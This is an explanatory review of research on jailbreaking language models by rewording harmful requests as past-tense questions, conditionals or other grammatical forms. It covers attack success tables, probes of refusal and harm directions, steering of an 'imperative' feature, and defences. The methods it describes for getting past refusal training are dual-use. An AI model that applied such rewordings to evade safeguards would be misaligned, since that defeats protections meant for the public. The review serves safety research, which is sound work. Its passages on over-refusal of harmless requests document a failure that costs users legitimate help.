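Three judges evaluated the answers. GPT-4 rated each one from 1 to 10 for how fully it carried out the original harmful request. Llama 3 70B, under a stricter instruction, counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave harmful content with specific details. The third judge, a rule-based check, was crude. It flagged 34% of GPT-4o mini's answers to direct requests, while the other two flagged 1%.

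The table gives attack success rates. GPT-4 is the judge except where the heading names Llama 3.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense (Llama 3 as judge) | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |
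| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

People usually cite the rise in attack success rate from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. Llama 3 8B resisted the attacks best, but it was the only model run with a system prompt written to encourage refusals, so its training may not be the reason.

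GPT-4o wasn't easy to attack in general. An older attack adds a string of odd characters, found by automated search, to the end of a request. According to the Llama 3 judge, strings optimised on another model worked for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on GPT-4o. Past-tense questions worked for 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o. Developers trained the research model R2D2 specifically to resist such strings, but that training evidently did little against ordinary questions about the past.

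The two o1 models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI had trained that reasoning on its usage policies, but they did no better than the other models. A separate OpenAI filter in front of them blocked 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

### Counting the tries

Andriushchenko and Flammarion don't state how many tries each direct request got. If each got one, comparing 1% with 88% is unfair. With an average success rate of 1% per try, 20 tries would succeed for at most 18% of requests. But the 1% is a single request out of 100, so the true rate could easily be 3%, and 20 tries could then succeed for up to 46% of requests.

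They also report that the first past-tense attempt succeeded for 57% of requests on GPT-4o, compared with the same 1% for direct requests, so extra tries can't explain the difference. Klerings and colleagues later gave direct commands ten tries, as many as every other form. In every model, commands still drew fewer harmful answers than whichever other form drew the most.

Extra tries inflate the 88% success rate. Each past-tense try used a new rewording, so the attack benefited from varied wording as well as repetition. A fair control would have been 20 rewordings of the direct request in the present tense. Mistakes by the judge also add up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, 20 tries will produce at least one false alarm for about a third of requests. The single-attempt rate is therefore a better measure of how much the change of tense matters.

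### More than a change of tense

The two apple-tree requests differ in more than tense. The past-tense version is also a question instead of a command, is about grafting done by strangers, includes a date, and is no longer a request for a guide. Any of these differences could make a model more willing to answer.

Klerings and colleagues also tested present-tense questions, to separate the effect of mood from that of tense. Within ten tries, a model whose only safety examples were commands gave harmful answers to none of the commands, 38% of the present-tense questions and 58% of the past-tense ones. In that model, at least, turning the command into a question increased harmful answers more than putting the question in the past tense did.

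The rewording also matters because it changes what the model has to produce. "Write a limerick about a goat" becomes "How did people write limericks about goats?", which is best answered with advice on limericks. The results by type of harm fit this. On most models, the attack worked almost every time for hacking, fraud and economic harm, and less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more conspicuous words, which are enough to trigger a refusal. They also noticed that the attack worked well when a request called for general knowledge but struggled when it was very specific, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event. This also fits, since it is easier to ask for general knowledge than for a particular poem with a question about the past.

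### Past and future

Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment with questions about the future to check whether the past tense had a special effect. As judged by GPT-4, all ten models gave fewer harmful answers to these than to past-tense questions. The gap ranged from 4 percentage points for R2D2 to 49 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to the other judges, only R2D2 gave more harmful answers to the future-tense questions.

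Comparing past-tense requests with future-tense ones is in some ways more informative than comparing them with direct requests, because the past and future versions are both questions and neither asks for a guide. If models answered simply because refusal training included few questions, the future tense should have worked about as well as the past, but it worked less well. One explanation Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose is that the training data contained more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones. This is hard to check because most of the companies don't publish their data.

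Their other explanation is that models treat questions about the past as more innocent. "How did people graft apple trees?" sounds like curiosity, while "How will people graft apple trees?" could come from someone making plans. On this view, models respond differently to the two tenses because they imply different purposes.

Answers about the future may also contain less information. A model asked how apple grafting will be done in 2050 may speculate about robots instead of explaining the technique. If the topic were harmful, a judge would probably mark a vague forecast as harmless, so the success rate would fall even if the model refused no more often. The exact wording of the future-tense requests would help in assessing this explanation, but the preprint's appendix prints the past-tense instruction in place of the future-tense one.

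### A historian's question

Andriushchenko and Flammarion believe models fail mainly because past-tense requests fall outside the range of examples in refusal training. They point out that refusal training in English often carries over to other languages. They guess that models represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways, but represent the past and present tenses differently. In support, they show that GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to refuse past-tense requests once they fine-tuned it on examples of such refusals.

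I don't think that evidence settles it.

If a model answers a past-tense question because it sounds like a historian's, training the model to refuse such questions would still stop it from answering, because it would learn to refuse historians. Differences in how models represent the tenses don't seem to hide the harm, since the probe from Klerings and colleagues transferred from commands to the other forms.

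Summaries of the o1 models' reasoning give direct evidence that the rewording changes the purpose models attribute to the asker. When these models gave harmful answers, they often acknowledged in their reasoning that the request might be harmful, then answered because it concerned history. They seem to have noticed the danger but misjudged the asker's purpose.

In *Friend or Foe*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) reworded harmful requests in five ways, including putting them in the past tense. For both the original and reworded requests, they gave four models a multiple-choice question about what the user wanted: to do something harmful, to learn something general, or to learn how to defend against harm. The models chose the harmful purpose 99 to 100% of the time for the original requests, but chose general knowledge 94 to 99% of the time for the reworded ones. Only 20 of the 100 reworded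 requests were in the past tense, and the published figures pool all five kinds.

Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, report results for past-tense rewording alone. They used 11 models as filters that rated a user's motive from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless) and passed any request rated 2 or higher. On average, the filters passed 1.5% of 100 direct requests and 75% of the same requests reworded in the past tense. GPT-5 gave one of the reworded requests the top rating on the grounds that it showed "an academic or educational interest".

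So the past tense does change the implied purpose, at least as judged by models, which weakens the case that refusal attached to syntax. But that doesn't justify the models' answers. One of the worked examples that guided the rewording was about the 2020s, and another was about "the recent past". A method that worked a few years ago usually still works. A sensible response would cover the history and leave out the instructions, whether or not the user is really a historian.

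### How usable the answers were

A harmful answer to a question about the past might be less useful than an answer to the direct request. The 2024 experiment partly guards against this because the judges compared each answer with the original request, so a historical account that didn't help with the original task should have scored poorly.

Still, the judges disagreed a lot. When an answer had to contain specific details, the success rate fell from 88% to 65% on GPT-4o and from 82% to 41% on Phi-3 Mini. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also read answers from the o1 models and found many of limited use to an attacker. Some explained in general terms how to write an article instead of supplying it, and some left out the detailed recipe. They concluded that the o1 models' reasoning had made the answers less informative rather than refusals more common, and called for finer measures of usefulness.

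Researchers could compare the usefulness of the answers by removing the refusal direction from an open model, as Arditi and colleagues did, so that it answers both the original request and its past-tense version. Any remaining difference in usefulness would come from the question and not from refusal. Without that comparison, the success rates show that models answered many more requests, but not how much an attacker gained.

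### Models of 2025

Later tests suggest that the weakness persists in models released after 2024. Xu and colleagues sent one past-tense version of each JailbreakBench request to the 11 models they tested and got harmful answers to 59% on average. The rates ranged from 43% for Step-2, a Chinese model, to 73% for OpenAI's o4-mini, with GPT-5 at 56%. GPT-4o's rate was 52%, close to its 57% on a single attempt in 2024.

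These rates probably overstate the attack's success. The judge received only the answer, with instructions to flag any information that someone could plausibly misuse. Xu and colleagues warn that a flagged answer may not be correct or practical. They also give no success rate for direct requests. Ding and colleagues tested both forms on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, using two collections of requests, and got harmful answers to between 45 and 72% of past-tense versions, compared with 0 to 4% of direct requests.

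*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested three models from late 2025 on 60 requests about crimes and deceptions familiar in Nigeria. In English, the past framing raised the rate of unsafe answers from 38% to 83% for GPT-5.1, from 73% to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 60% to 85% for Claude Opus 4.5. Direct requests already drew unsafe answers so often that the requests or the judge's standards must differ considerably from those in the other studies.

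Their past framing adds a phrase such as "5 years ago", but the verb in their printed example stays in the present tense. If their other requests follow the same pattern, the mention of past time made the difference, not the grammatical tense. That is better explained by a change in the request's implied purpose than by a reliance on verb forms.

The future framing made all three models safer than they were with direct requests, whereas in 2024 it made every model less safe. The wording of the direct requests may explain the reversal. Said and Sani wrote theirs as "how to" questions, while many of the direct requests in JailbreakBench are commands. Some of the drop in safety that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw with the future tense may therefore have come from turning commands into questions, although the models and topics also differed.

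## Requests put as questions, conditionals and statements

Klerings and colleagues tested seven rewordings, including the past tense. They also looked inside the models for whatever links grammar to refusal.

### Eight forms of one request

Both the harmful and harmless commands in their benchmark come from JailbreakBench. The harmless ones are meant to look suspicious, but a model can answer them safely. The table illustrates the eight forms with a request that nobody would refuse.

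| Form | Harmless illustration |
|---|---|
| Command | Explain how to graft an apple tree. |
| Statement | I need an explanation of how to graft an apple tree. |
| Conditional | If someone wanted to graft an apple tree, how would they do it? |
| Noun form | Steps in the grafting of an apple tree |
| Present-tense question | How do people graft an apple tree? |
| Past-tense question | How did people graft an apple tree? |
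| Future-tense question | How will people graft an apple tree? |
| Passive question | How is an apple tree grafted? |

Klerings and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite the requests. The model sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request, apparently because of its own safety training, so they allowed five attempts at each request and rewrote the remaining test requests by hand.

The present-tense question separates mood from tense. It is also the comparison for the passive question, which differs from it only in voice. The conditional is harder to classify because it usually adds a hypothetical to a question. Klerings and colleagues left out the subjunctive because conditionals already express hypotheticals, and they left out reported speech because it doesn't suit first-person requests.

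The study tested 16 open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. An answer counted as a success only if WildGuard labelled it both compliant and harmful.

In all 16 models, conditionals drew harmful answers most often. Compared with commands, they raised ASR@10 by at least 15 percentage points (Tulu 3 70B) and as much as 71 (Apertus 8B). Larger models didn't reliably have smaller gaps between the two forms, and in the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek families the larger model had the larger gap. Tulu 3's good result may be partly due to its recommended system prompt, which describes it as "helpful and harmless". The other models either have no recommended prompt or have one that asks only for helpfulness.

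Reporting the worst of seven rewordings tends to exaggerate a gap, because one will look worst by chance even if all seven are equally bad. Klerings and colleagues resampled their requests 10,000 times, picked the worst form again each time, and still found a gap in every model. The same form was worst in all eight model families, which is more convincing than the resampling. If the seven forms were equally bad and each family counted as a single model, the chance of this would be 1 in 7^7, or about 1 in 800,000.

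### Mood against tense

The detailed figures come from Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model that is not one of the 16. Klerings and colleagues used it to study internal activations because researchers have already catalogued its features. Here they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each request has only one answer.

| Form | Harmful requests answered (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) |
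|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | 2 | 30 |
| Passive question | 10 | 8 |
| Present-tense question | 11 | 16 |
| Future-tense question | 12 | 16 |
| Past-tense question | 17 | 17 |
| Noun form | 21 | 13 |
| Conditional | 24 | 8 |

Turning commands into present-tense questions raised the number of harmful answers from 0 to 11, and putting those questions in the past tense raised it to 17. So about two-thirds of the effect of past-tense questions came from their being questions, at least in this model. The other six harmful answers could easily be due to chance, but Klerings and colleagues also report an additional effect of the past tense in their wider results.

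Changing the grammatical voice, which hardly affects the implied purpose, made no real difference to how often the model gave harmful answers. The model answered the conditional and the noun form most often, and these forms also distance the asker most from the act. Implied purpose explains this pattern better than a general weakness in handling unfamiliar grammar.

On Gemma 2 2B, the gap between commands and conditionals was 24 points with one answer per request and 60 points in ASR@10. The range of 15 to 71 points for the 16 models is also in ASR@10, so it doesn't measure how much a conditional raises the chance of a harmful answer on a single try.

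Repeating a prompt can by itself make it much more likely to succeed at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 160 unaltered prompts from an earlier study on Llama 2 7B, 50 times each and with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the prompts, compared with the 31% that the earlier study had reported with a single try. Klerings and colleagues gave commands ten tries too, so repetition could have widened the gap they found between commands and other phrasings, but it couldn't have created it.

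The judge, WildGuard, is a smaller worry. The comparison with human labels covered only about 15 responses for each form, so it would probably not reveal whether WildGuard is more likely to flag the speculative answers that conditionals invite.

### Whether the model still detects harm

A model could answer a harmful conditional because it has failed to detect the harm. Klerings and colleagues used their probe to check. They averaged a model's activations over the tokens of each request, and then took one average over the harmful commands and another over the harmless ones. For a new request, they calculated

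score = similarity to the harmful average − similarity to the harmless average

in every layer. If the mean score over the layers was positive, the probe classified the request as harmful.

Klerings and colleagues trained the probe on 70% of the commands and tested it on the other 30% of the requests. Since the test requests were the same in every form, any difference in accuracy would have to come from the rewording. Accuracy stayed near 70% in every form. They conclude that the models' ability to represent harm is "largely intact" and that something else must explain the failures to refuse.

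A probe that is wrong three times in ten is weak support for that conclusion. Gemma 2 2B refused all the harmful commands and 25 of the harmless ones, which would make it 87.5% accurate as a classifier of commands. Whatever its refusals depend on therefore separates harmful from harmless commands better than this kind of probe generally does. Each test set also has only about 60 requests, so a modest drop in accuracy on conditionals could go unnoticed.

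Wang and colleagues' work on probes raises a more serious objection. Their probes reacted to alarming words as well as to characteristic phrasing, and wrongly flagged between 40 and 80% of harmless requests that contained such words, for example one about how to "kill" a running computer program. Changing the grammar of a request leaves most of its content words in place. For example, every row of the first table contains "apple tree" and some form of "graft". A probe that had learned only a list of alarming words would therefore transfer from commands to conditionals just as well as one that had learned to recognise harm.

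JailbreakBench partly guards against this, because its harmless requests share topics with the harmful ones. This overlap probably also explains why the probe scored 70% instead of the 98% that Wang and colleagues got on collections that differ in style. The result is good evidence that changing the grammar doesn't disrupt the information the probe uses, but weaker evidence that this information is about harm.

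Zhao and colleagues offer better evidence that a model can represent harm and still answer. Chat software adds a few markers after the user's message to show that it is the model's turn. They compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last marker, using harmful requests that a model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They then checked which of these two groups the model's mistakes, harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused, were closer to at each position.

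The model's activations grouped requests by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, but by whether the model would go on to refuse at the last marker, a few tokens later. When the model wrongly answered a harmful request, its activations were close to those for refused harmful requests at the first position and to those for answered harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were almost at right angles, with a similarity of about 0.1.

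Both directions can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two directions would have opposite effects. They added a question to each instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction, such as one about making a cake, the model replied "No". Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction changed this reply to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction left the reply unchanged.

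The test establishes that the directions differ, but its second half is ambiguous because "No" is both the correct reply for a harmless instruction and the sort of word that begins a refusal. The refusal direction might leave the model's assessment unchanged, or it might make "No" more probable whatever the assessment is. Zhao and colleagues also tested harmful instructions, for which the correct reply was "Certainly". Pushing the model towards refusal made it answer "No" to these as well, in effect denying that they were harmful, so the direction evidently promotes negative words.

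A reader of the online summary argued that a model that replies "No" to a question hasn't declined to answer it. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it may work shallowly, by eliciting the words models use to refuse. It remains unclear whether models represent the idea of declining at all.

Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall in successful attacks, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. On Qwen 2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests, caught 18%. The attacks used persuasion, prompt templates and strings of odd characters, so these results don't directly cover conditionals or questions. They do show that the kind of failure Klerings and colleagues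 propose occurs, though it may not be universal. *HARC* (2026), a later study that trains models to link the two signals, reports that attacks suppress both before the model starts its answer.

### The search for an "imperative" feature

If models usually represent the harm in a conditional, something else must be lowering the refusal signal. Klerings and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into a few components from a large dictionary. Each component, called a feature, ideally corresponds to one recognisable property of the text. A language model generates a short label for each feature based on the passages that activate it.

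The search adapts a method from Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*. Let R be the strength of the refusal signal, measured by how far the activation in a middle layer points along the refusal direction. The gradient of R shows which small changes in an earlier layer would raise R fastest. Each feature in that earlier layer then gets a score:

score of a feature = direction of the feature · gradient of R

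The dot is the dot product, which is large when two directions line up. A high score means that slightly increasing the feature early on would strengthen the refusal signal later.

The gradient is most informative for requests that a model only just answers, so Klerings and colleagues computed it on harmful conditionals that Gemma 2 2B had answered. They kept features that were more active in commands than in conditionals and took the 50 with the highest scores in each of the first five layers. From these they used the labels to choose features that seemed to concern grammar or phrasing. Most of their analysis is about one feature in layer 5, labelled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands".

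The model had given harmful answers to 97 requests across the seven forms other than commands. When Klerings and colleagues strengthened the imperative feature without changing the wording of the requests, the model refused all 97. They had found the feature using only conditionals, but it worked equally well on every other form. Strengthening three randomly chosen features by the same amount made the model refuse 18% of the requests on average, apparently because almost any disturbance changes its response to a few borderline requests.

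Strengthening the feature also made the model refuse harmless requests it had previously answered, but less often. It refused between 49% and 66% of them, depending on the form.

Weakening the feature did much less. Klerings and colleagues tried this on the 100 harmful commands, all of which the model had refused. The model now complied with 23% of them without providing anything harmful. For example, it wrote a lament for the people it had been asked to attack instead of a hateful essay. It gave harmful answers to only 8%. It also answered nine of the 25 harmless commands (36%) that it had wrongly refused.

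Two larger models gave similar results. Strengthening a comparable feature made Qwen 2.5 7B refuse 97% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and Llama 3.1 8B refuse 98%. Weakening it made Qwen give harmful answers to 23% of commands and Llama to 3%.

### What the feature represents

The 100% figure is less surprising given how the feature and its strength were chosen. Klerings and colleagues selected the feature because a small increase in it would raise the refusal signal, and they chose the strength that raised the signal most. The random features were not selected this way, and their strength was tuned for a different feature. A more demanding comparison would use features that score equally high but have nothing to do with grammar.

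Such features probably exist, because Lee and colleagues found some in the same model. They started from three borderline requests they had written, including one about a strategy for hugging a person. The highest-scoring features for these requests concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. For a question about bacteria, one of the top features concerned infectious disease. All of these features relate to meaning. Klerings and colleagues found grammatical features with a similar search because they filtered for them and then chose among the labels. Their experiment shows that a grammatical feature can drive refusal, but it can't show that grammar is the main influence.

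The method came out of a two-week research sprint, and Lee and colleagues called it very preliminary. They said it was sensitive to phrasing and didn't think it gave interpretable results for requests far from the borderline.

The grammatical filter has its own weakness, because its commands and conditionals came from different sources. To find features that respond to commands, Klerings and colleagues needed sentences unrelated to safety. They took the commands from scripts of *The Big Bang Theory*, a television comedy, and from Wikipedia editors' debates about deleting articles. A feature could therefore pass the filter because it responds to sitcom dialogue. Since the filter removed only features with no difference or a difference in the wrong direction, identifying grammatical features depended mostly on the labels.

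The feature labels, which Klerings and colleagues acknowledge are rough summaries, describe something slightly different from grammar. Nine features passed every stage of the search, and seven of them turned more than 90% of the answered harmful requests into refusals. Two of those seven respond to phrases beginning with "how to", and others respond to phrases that express actions or instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the label of the corresponding feature mentions "getting guidance or instructions".

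"How to graft an apple tree" isn't a command, but like a command, it apparently comes from someone who wants instructions. If these features represent that desire for instructions, they reflect the request's implied purpose at least as much as its syntax, and strengthening one would make a conditional resemble a request from someone who intends to carry out the task. It would help to know how active the features are in commands that don't ask for instructions, such as "Close the door", and in "how to" questions that contain no command.

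Klerings and colleagues raised the feature's activation to about one and a half times its recorded maximum, more than an ordinary sentence would produce, so this experiment tests what the feature can do. Weakening it in real commands comes closer to testing its normal role. If conditionals got harmful answers only because they lacked this feature, removing it from commands should have produced about as many harmful answers as conditionals did, 24 in 100, but it produced eight. On this crude comparison, the feature accounts for about a third of the gap between commands and conditionals, and the rest comes from other features or from something other than the missing command.

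### Does refusal need both harm and a command?

Klerings and colleagues describe refusal as a "soft AND-gate". An AND-gate switches on only when both its inputs are on, and here the inputs would be harmful content and the form of a command. In their conclusion, they go further and suggest that the syntactic signal is necessary for refusal but not sufficient.

It clearly isn't sufficient. In a control experiment, researchers gave three models 60 commands from a collection of everyday requests and repeated each one ten times.

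| Model | Harmful commands refused | Suspicious-looking harmless commands refused | Everyday commands refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 35% | 0% |
| Apertus 8B | 94% | 20% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 10% | 0% |

A command on its own almost never sets off a refusal. The request has to look at least a little dangerous.

A harmful request doesn't have to be a command for a model to refuse it. Gemma 2 2B refused 98% of harmful requests phrased as statements, and even with conditionals, the form that fared worst, it gave harmful answers to only 24 of 100 requests. If refusal strictly required a command, it would have refused none of these. Refusal learned from commands can also spread to another grammatical mood. When Klerings and colleagues trained a model on safety examples consisting only of commands, the share of statements that drew a harmful answer within ten tries fell from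 27% to 5%, though the training hardly helped with conditionals.

A sum fits the results better than a gate. Suppose a model refuses when

harm signal + form signal > threshold

An obviously harmful request is over the refusal threshold in most forms, and an everyday request is far below it in every form. A suspicious-looking request is close enough to the threshold that phrasing it as a command or statement can push it over, while phrasing it as a conditional can leave it just below. This would explain why strengthening the imperative feature affected nearly all the harmful requests that the model had answered, which were already close to the threshold, but only some of the harmless ones.

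The table for Gemma 2 2B also supports this account. If an unusual form made a model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, the difference between their refusal rates should shrink. For commands, the model refused 100% of the harmful requests and 25% of the harmless ones, a difference of 75 points. For conditionals, the rates were 76% and 8%, a difference of 68 points (counting every response that wasn't a harmful answer as a refusal). Across all eight forms, the difference stayed between 66 and 82 points, and it was largest for the passive question. The form mostly changed how often the model refused requests of either kind. Commands and statements led to the fewest harmful answers but also the most refusals of harmless requests.

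These results don't settle whether the form signal is a structural cue or an estimate of what the asker wants. Commands and statements both make the speaker's wish explicit, whereas "If someone wanted to graft an apple tree" attributes the wish to a hypothetical person. The high refusal rate for statements is hard to explain if the signal is strictly the grammar of commands, but easy to explain if refusal depends partly on an expressed wish.

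A causal study of a model from one of the families in the benchmark is consistent with either possibility. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested Olmo 3 7B on 42 pairs of matched requests. The experiment copied part of the model's internal activations from one request in a pair to the other and measured how far the response shifted toward the response to the first request. The copied part was a group of directions that carry moral content, starting with a single direction for harm and then adding more.

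As more moral content was transferred, the model's moral judgements followed it more closely, but refusal stopped changing at about the level reached with the harm direction alone. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson didn't vary the grammar of the requests, so grammatical form is only one possible explanation for that portion. Refusal also seems to depend on different things in different models. A less conclusive comparison suggested that in Llama 3.1 8B, refusal depends on a much broader range of moral content.

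The same study found that Olmo 3's representation of moral content was almost complete by the end of pretraining, and post-training only rotated it. The refusal direction was largely new, with a similarity of 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model. If post-training builds refusal almost from scratch, the particular sentences used in post-training could strongly influence what triggers a refusal, even though pretraining included every kind of sentence.

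### Two existing defences

Klerings and colleagues tested whether two stronger kinds of safety training, developed for other weaknesses, also help when a request's grammatical form changes.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its responses to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions, but that fell to between 2 and 16% when the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal. A model can therefore look safe just by learning to open with a refusal, and little remains to prevent a harmful answer if something gets the model past that opening.

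Qi and colleagues responded by training models on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, so that the models learn to recover partway through. This made models more robust to several attacks that interfere with the start of an answer, but it did little against changes of grammar. In Gemma 2 9B, the gap in ASR@10 between commands and the worst other form was 25 points without the extra training and 19 with it. With 100 requests, the six-point difference may be noise.

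This is roughly what one would expect, because deeper alignment helps a model keep refusing, or start refusing late, but doesn't directly change which requests it treats as needing a refusal. The problem with conditionals seems to arise earlier, before the model writes the first word of its answer.

Circuit breakers, the other defence, should have had a better chance. They target the harmful answer rather than any particular way of asking for it, so the grammar of the request shouldn't matter much. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that the activations behind harmful text point at right angles to their original direction, while the activations for harmless text stay the same. When such a model starts to produce something harmful, its output becomes incoherent. Averaged over direct requests and nine kinds of attack,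 circuit breakers cut the success rate from 77% to 10% in a Mistral model and from 38% to 4% in a Llama 3 model.

Klerings and colleagues found that harmful commands reliably set off the circuit breakers in these models, while requests in other forms mostly led to an ordinary refusal. They suggest that a model may process different forms along different internal pathways, and they count circuit breakers among the defences that fail to fix the problem. But an ordinary refusal still protects the user, and their discussion gives no attack success rates for these models. They describe a difference in how the models declined, which is a much milder failing than answering.

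Circuit breakers also made models refuse more harmless requests. Zou and colleagues found that they raised the rate of mistaken refusals on real conversations between people and ChatGPT from 2.0 to 3.4% in the Mistral model and from 2.2 to 6.2% in the Llama model. Klerings and colleagues also saw more refusals on the harmless half of JailbreakBench, which is a harder test than everyday conversation because those requests are designed to resemble harmful ones.

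## Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Klerings and colleagues kept the meaning of a request and changed its grammatical mood. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) instead kept a sentence's grammar and replaced its words until it meant something different or nothing at all. A model that still gives the original answer can't have worked it out from the sentence's meaning. An earlier test of this kind, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), found that models tended to accept false inferences such as "The actor was paid by the judge, so the actor paid the judge", where the conclusion reuses the words of the premise but reverses who paid whom.

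### Syntactic templates

Researchers find syntactic templates by using software to label every word in a text as a noun, verb, preposition and so on, then searching for sequences of labels that recur. In the earlier paper *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for sequences of four to eight labels. One of their example templates fits both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which share only the word "a".

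They found that models repeat templates more than people do. When models summarised film reviews, an average of 95% of their summaries contained at least one common template of six labels, compared with 38% of the human-written texts. About three-quarters of the templates from the open model OLMo 7B were among the most frequent sequences in a sample of its pretraining data, compared with about a third of randomly chosen sequences. The model had learned these templates by its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens. Post-training therefore starts with a model that already has a stock of sentence patterns.

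A template is only a rough measure of structure. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) points out that "I ate the mango with a spoon" has the same sequence of labels as "I liked the twist in the plot", but "with a spoon" modifies "ate" and "in the plot" modifies "the twist". Such cases seem uncommon in practice.

### Five versions of a question

Shaib and Suriyakumar's team illustrate their method with a question whose answer is "France".

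| Prompt type | Example | Same template? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

A model that follows meaning should answer "France" to the exact, synonym and paraphrase prompts. The other two prompts have no right answer, so answering "France" to them suggests that the model is relying on something other than meaning.

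That something could be a link between the template and a subject area. Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive when it is much more common in one area than in the data as a whole:

P(template | area) ≫ P(template)

If nearly all questions with a certain template are about geography, a model can do well by treating the template as a sign of geography. It will then go wrong when a question about food has the same template.

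They set two conditions for diagnosing this. The model must answer well in the area's own template, even when synonyms replace the original words, and it must do much worse when the same fact appears in another area's template. A model that never learned the facts fails the first condition, and a model that gives the same answer in any sentence fails the second. But a model that linked the area to certain words rather than to a grammatical pattern could meet both. The antonym and disfluent prompts help distinguish these cases.

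### One template for each area

In ordinary text, subject, vocabulary and grammar vary together, so it is hard to know which of them a model is using. Shaib and colleagues built a training set in which they controlled this link. They took pairs of names from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, and sorted them by relation: a place and its country, a person and their occupation, a creative work and its genre. They treated each relation as a subject area and gave it its own sentence template. The template for countries produced sentences like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France."

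The set had 21,606 examples from 17 relations. Every sentence for a given relation used the same template, but each template would make up only about 6% of the whole set if the relations were equally common.

They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models, an earlier generation of the Allen Institute's open models, on these sentences. Then they checked how often each model completed a sentence with the right partner. The table gives accuracy for the post-trained versions, first in the subject area's own template and then in another area's.

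| Prompt type | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

With exact prompts, the largest model lost more than half its accuracy when the template was switched to one from another subject area. The base versions had similar results. The average drop across all six models was 51 points, and neither size nor post-training eliminated it.

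The drop is less alarming than it looks, because the sentences are deliberately vague. Shaib and colleagues avoided phrases such as "is located in" so that the wording wouldn't reveal the subject area. But this leaves sentences such as "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" with more than one reasonable ending, including "the Seine". The template is almost the only clue to which answer the researchers want, so a model that relies on it is using a pattern it learned from the training data.

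Some of the models' mistakes are reasonable answers to a different question. In the template for what kind of thing something is, a model completed a sentence about Catalonia with "province" instead of "Spain". In the country template, where the expected answer for London was the United Kingdom, a model wrote "England".

So a model can learn to infer the subject area from a sentence pattern when little else indicates it. This experiment can't show how much the model relies on the pattern when the wording is clear, as it is in most real requests.

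*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a related experiment that linked question templates to attributes such as a person's profession and varied the strength of the link. As the link grew stronger, most methods for detecting a model's invented answers got worse. A method based on how low a probability the model assigns to a text went from almost perfect to very poor, presumably because the template led the model to assign false answers a high probability.

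### Antonyms and nonsense

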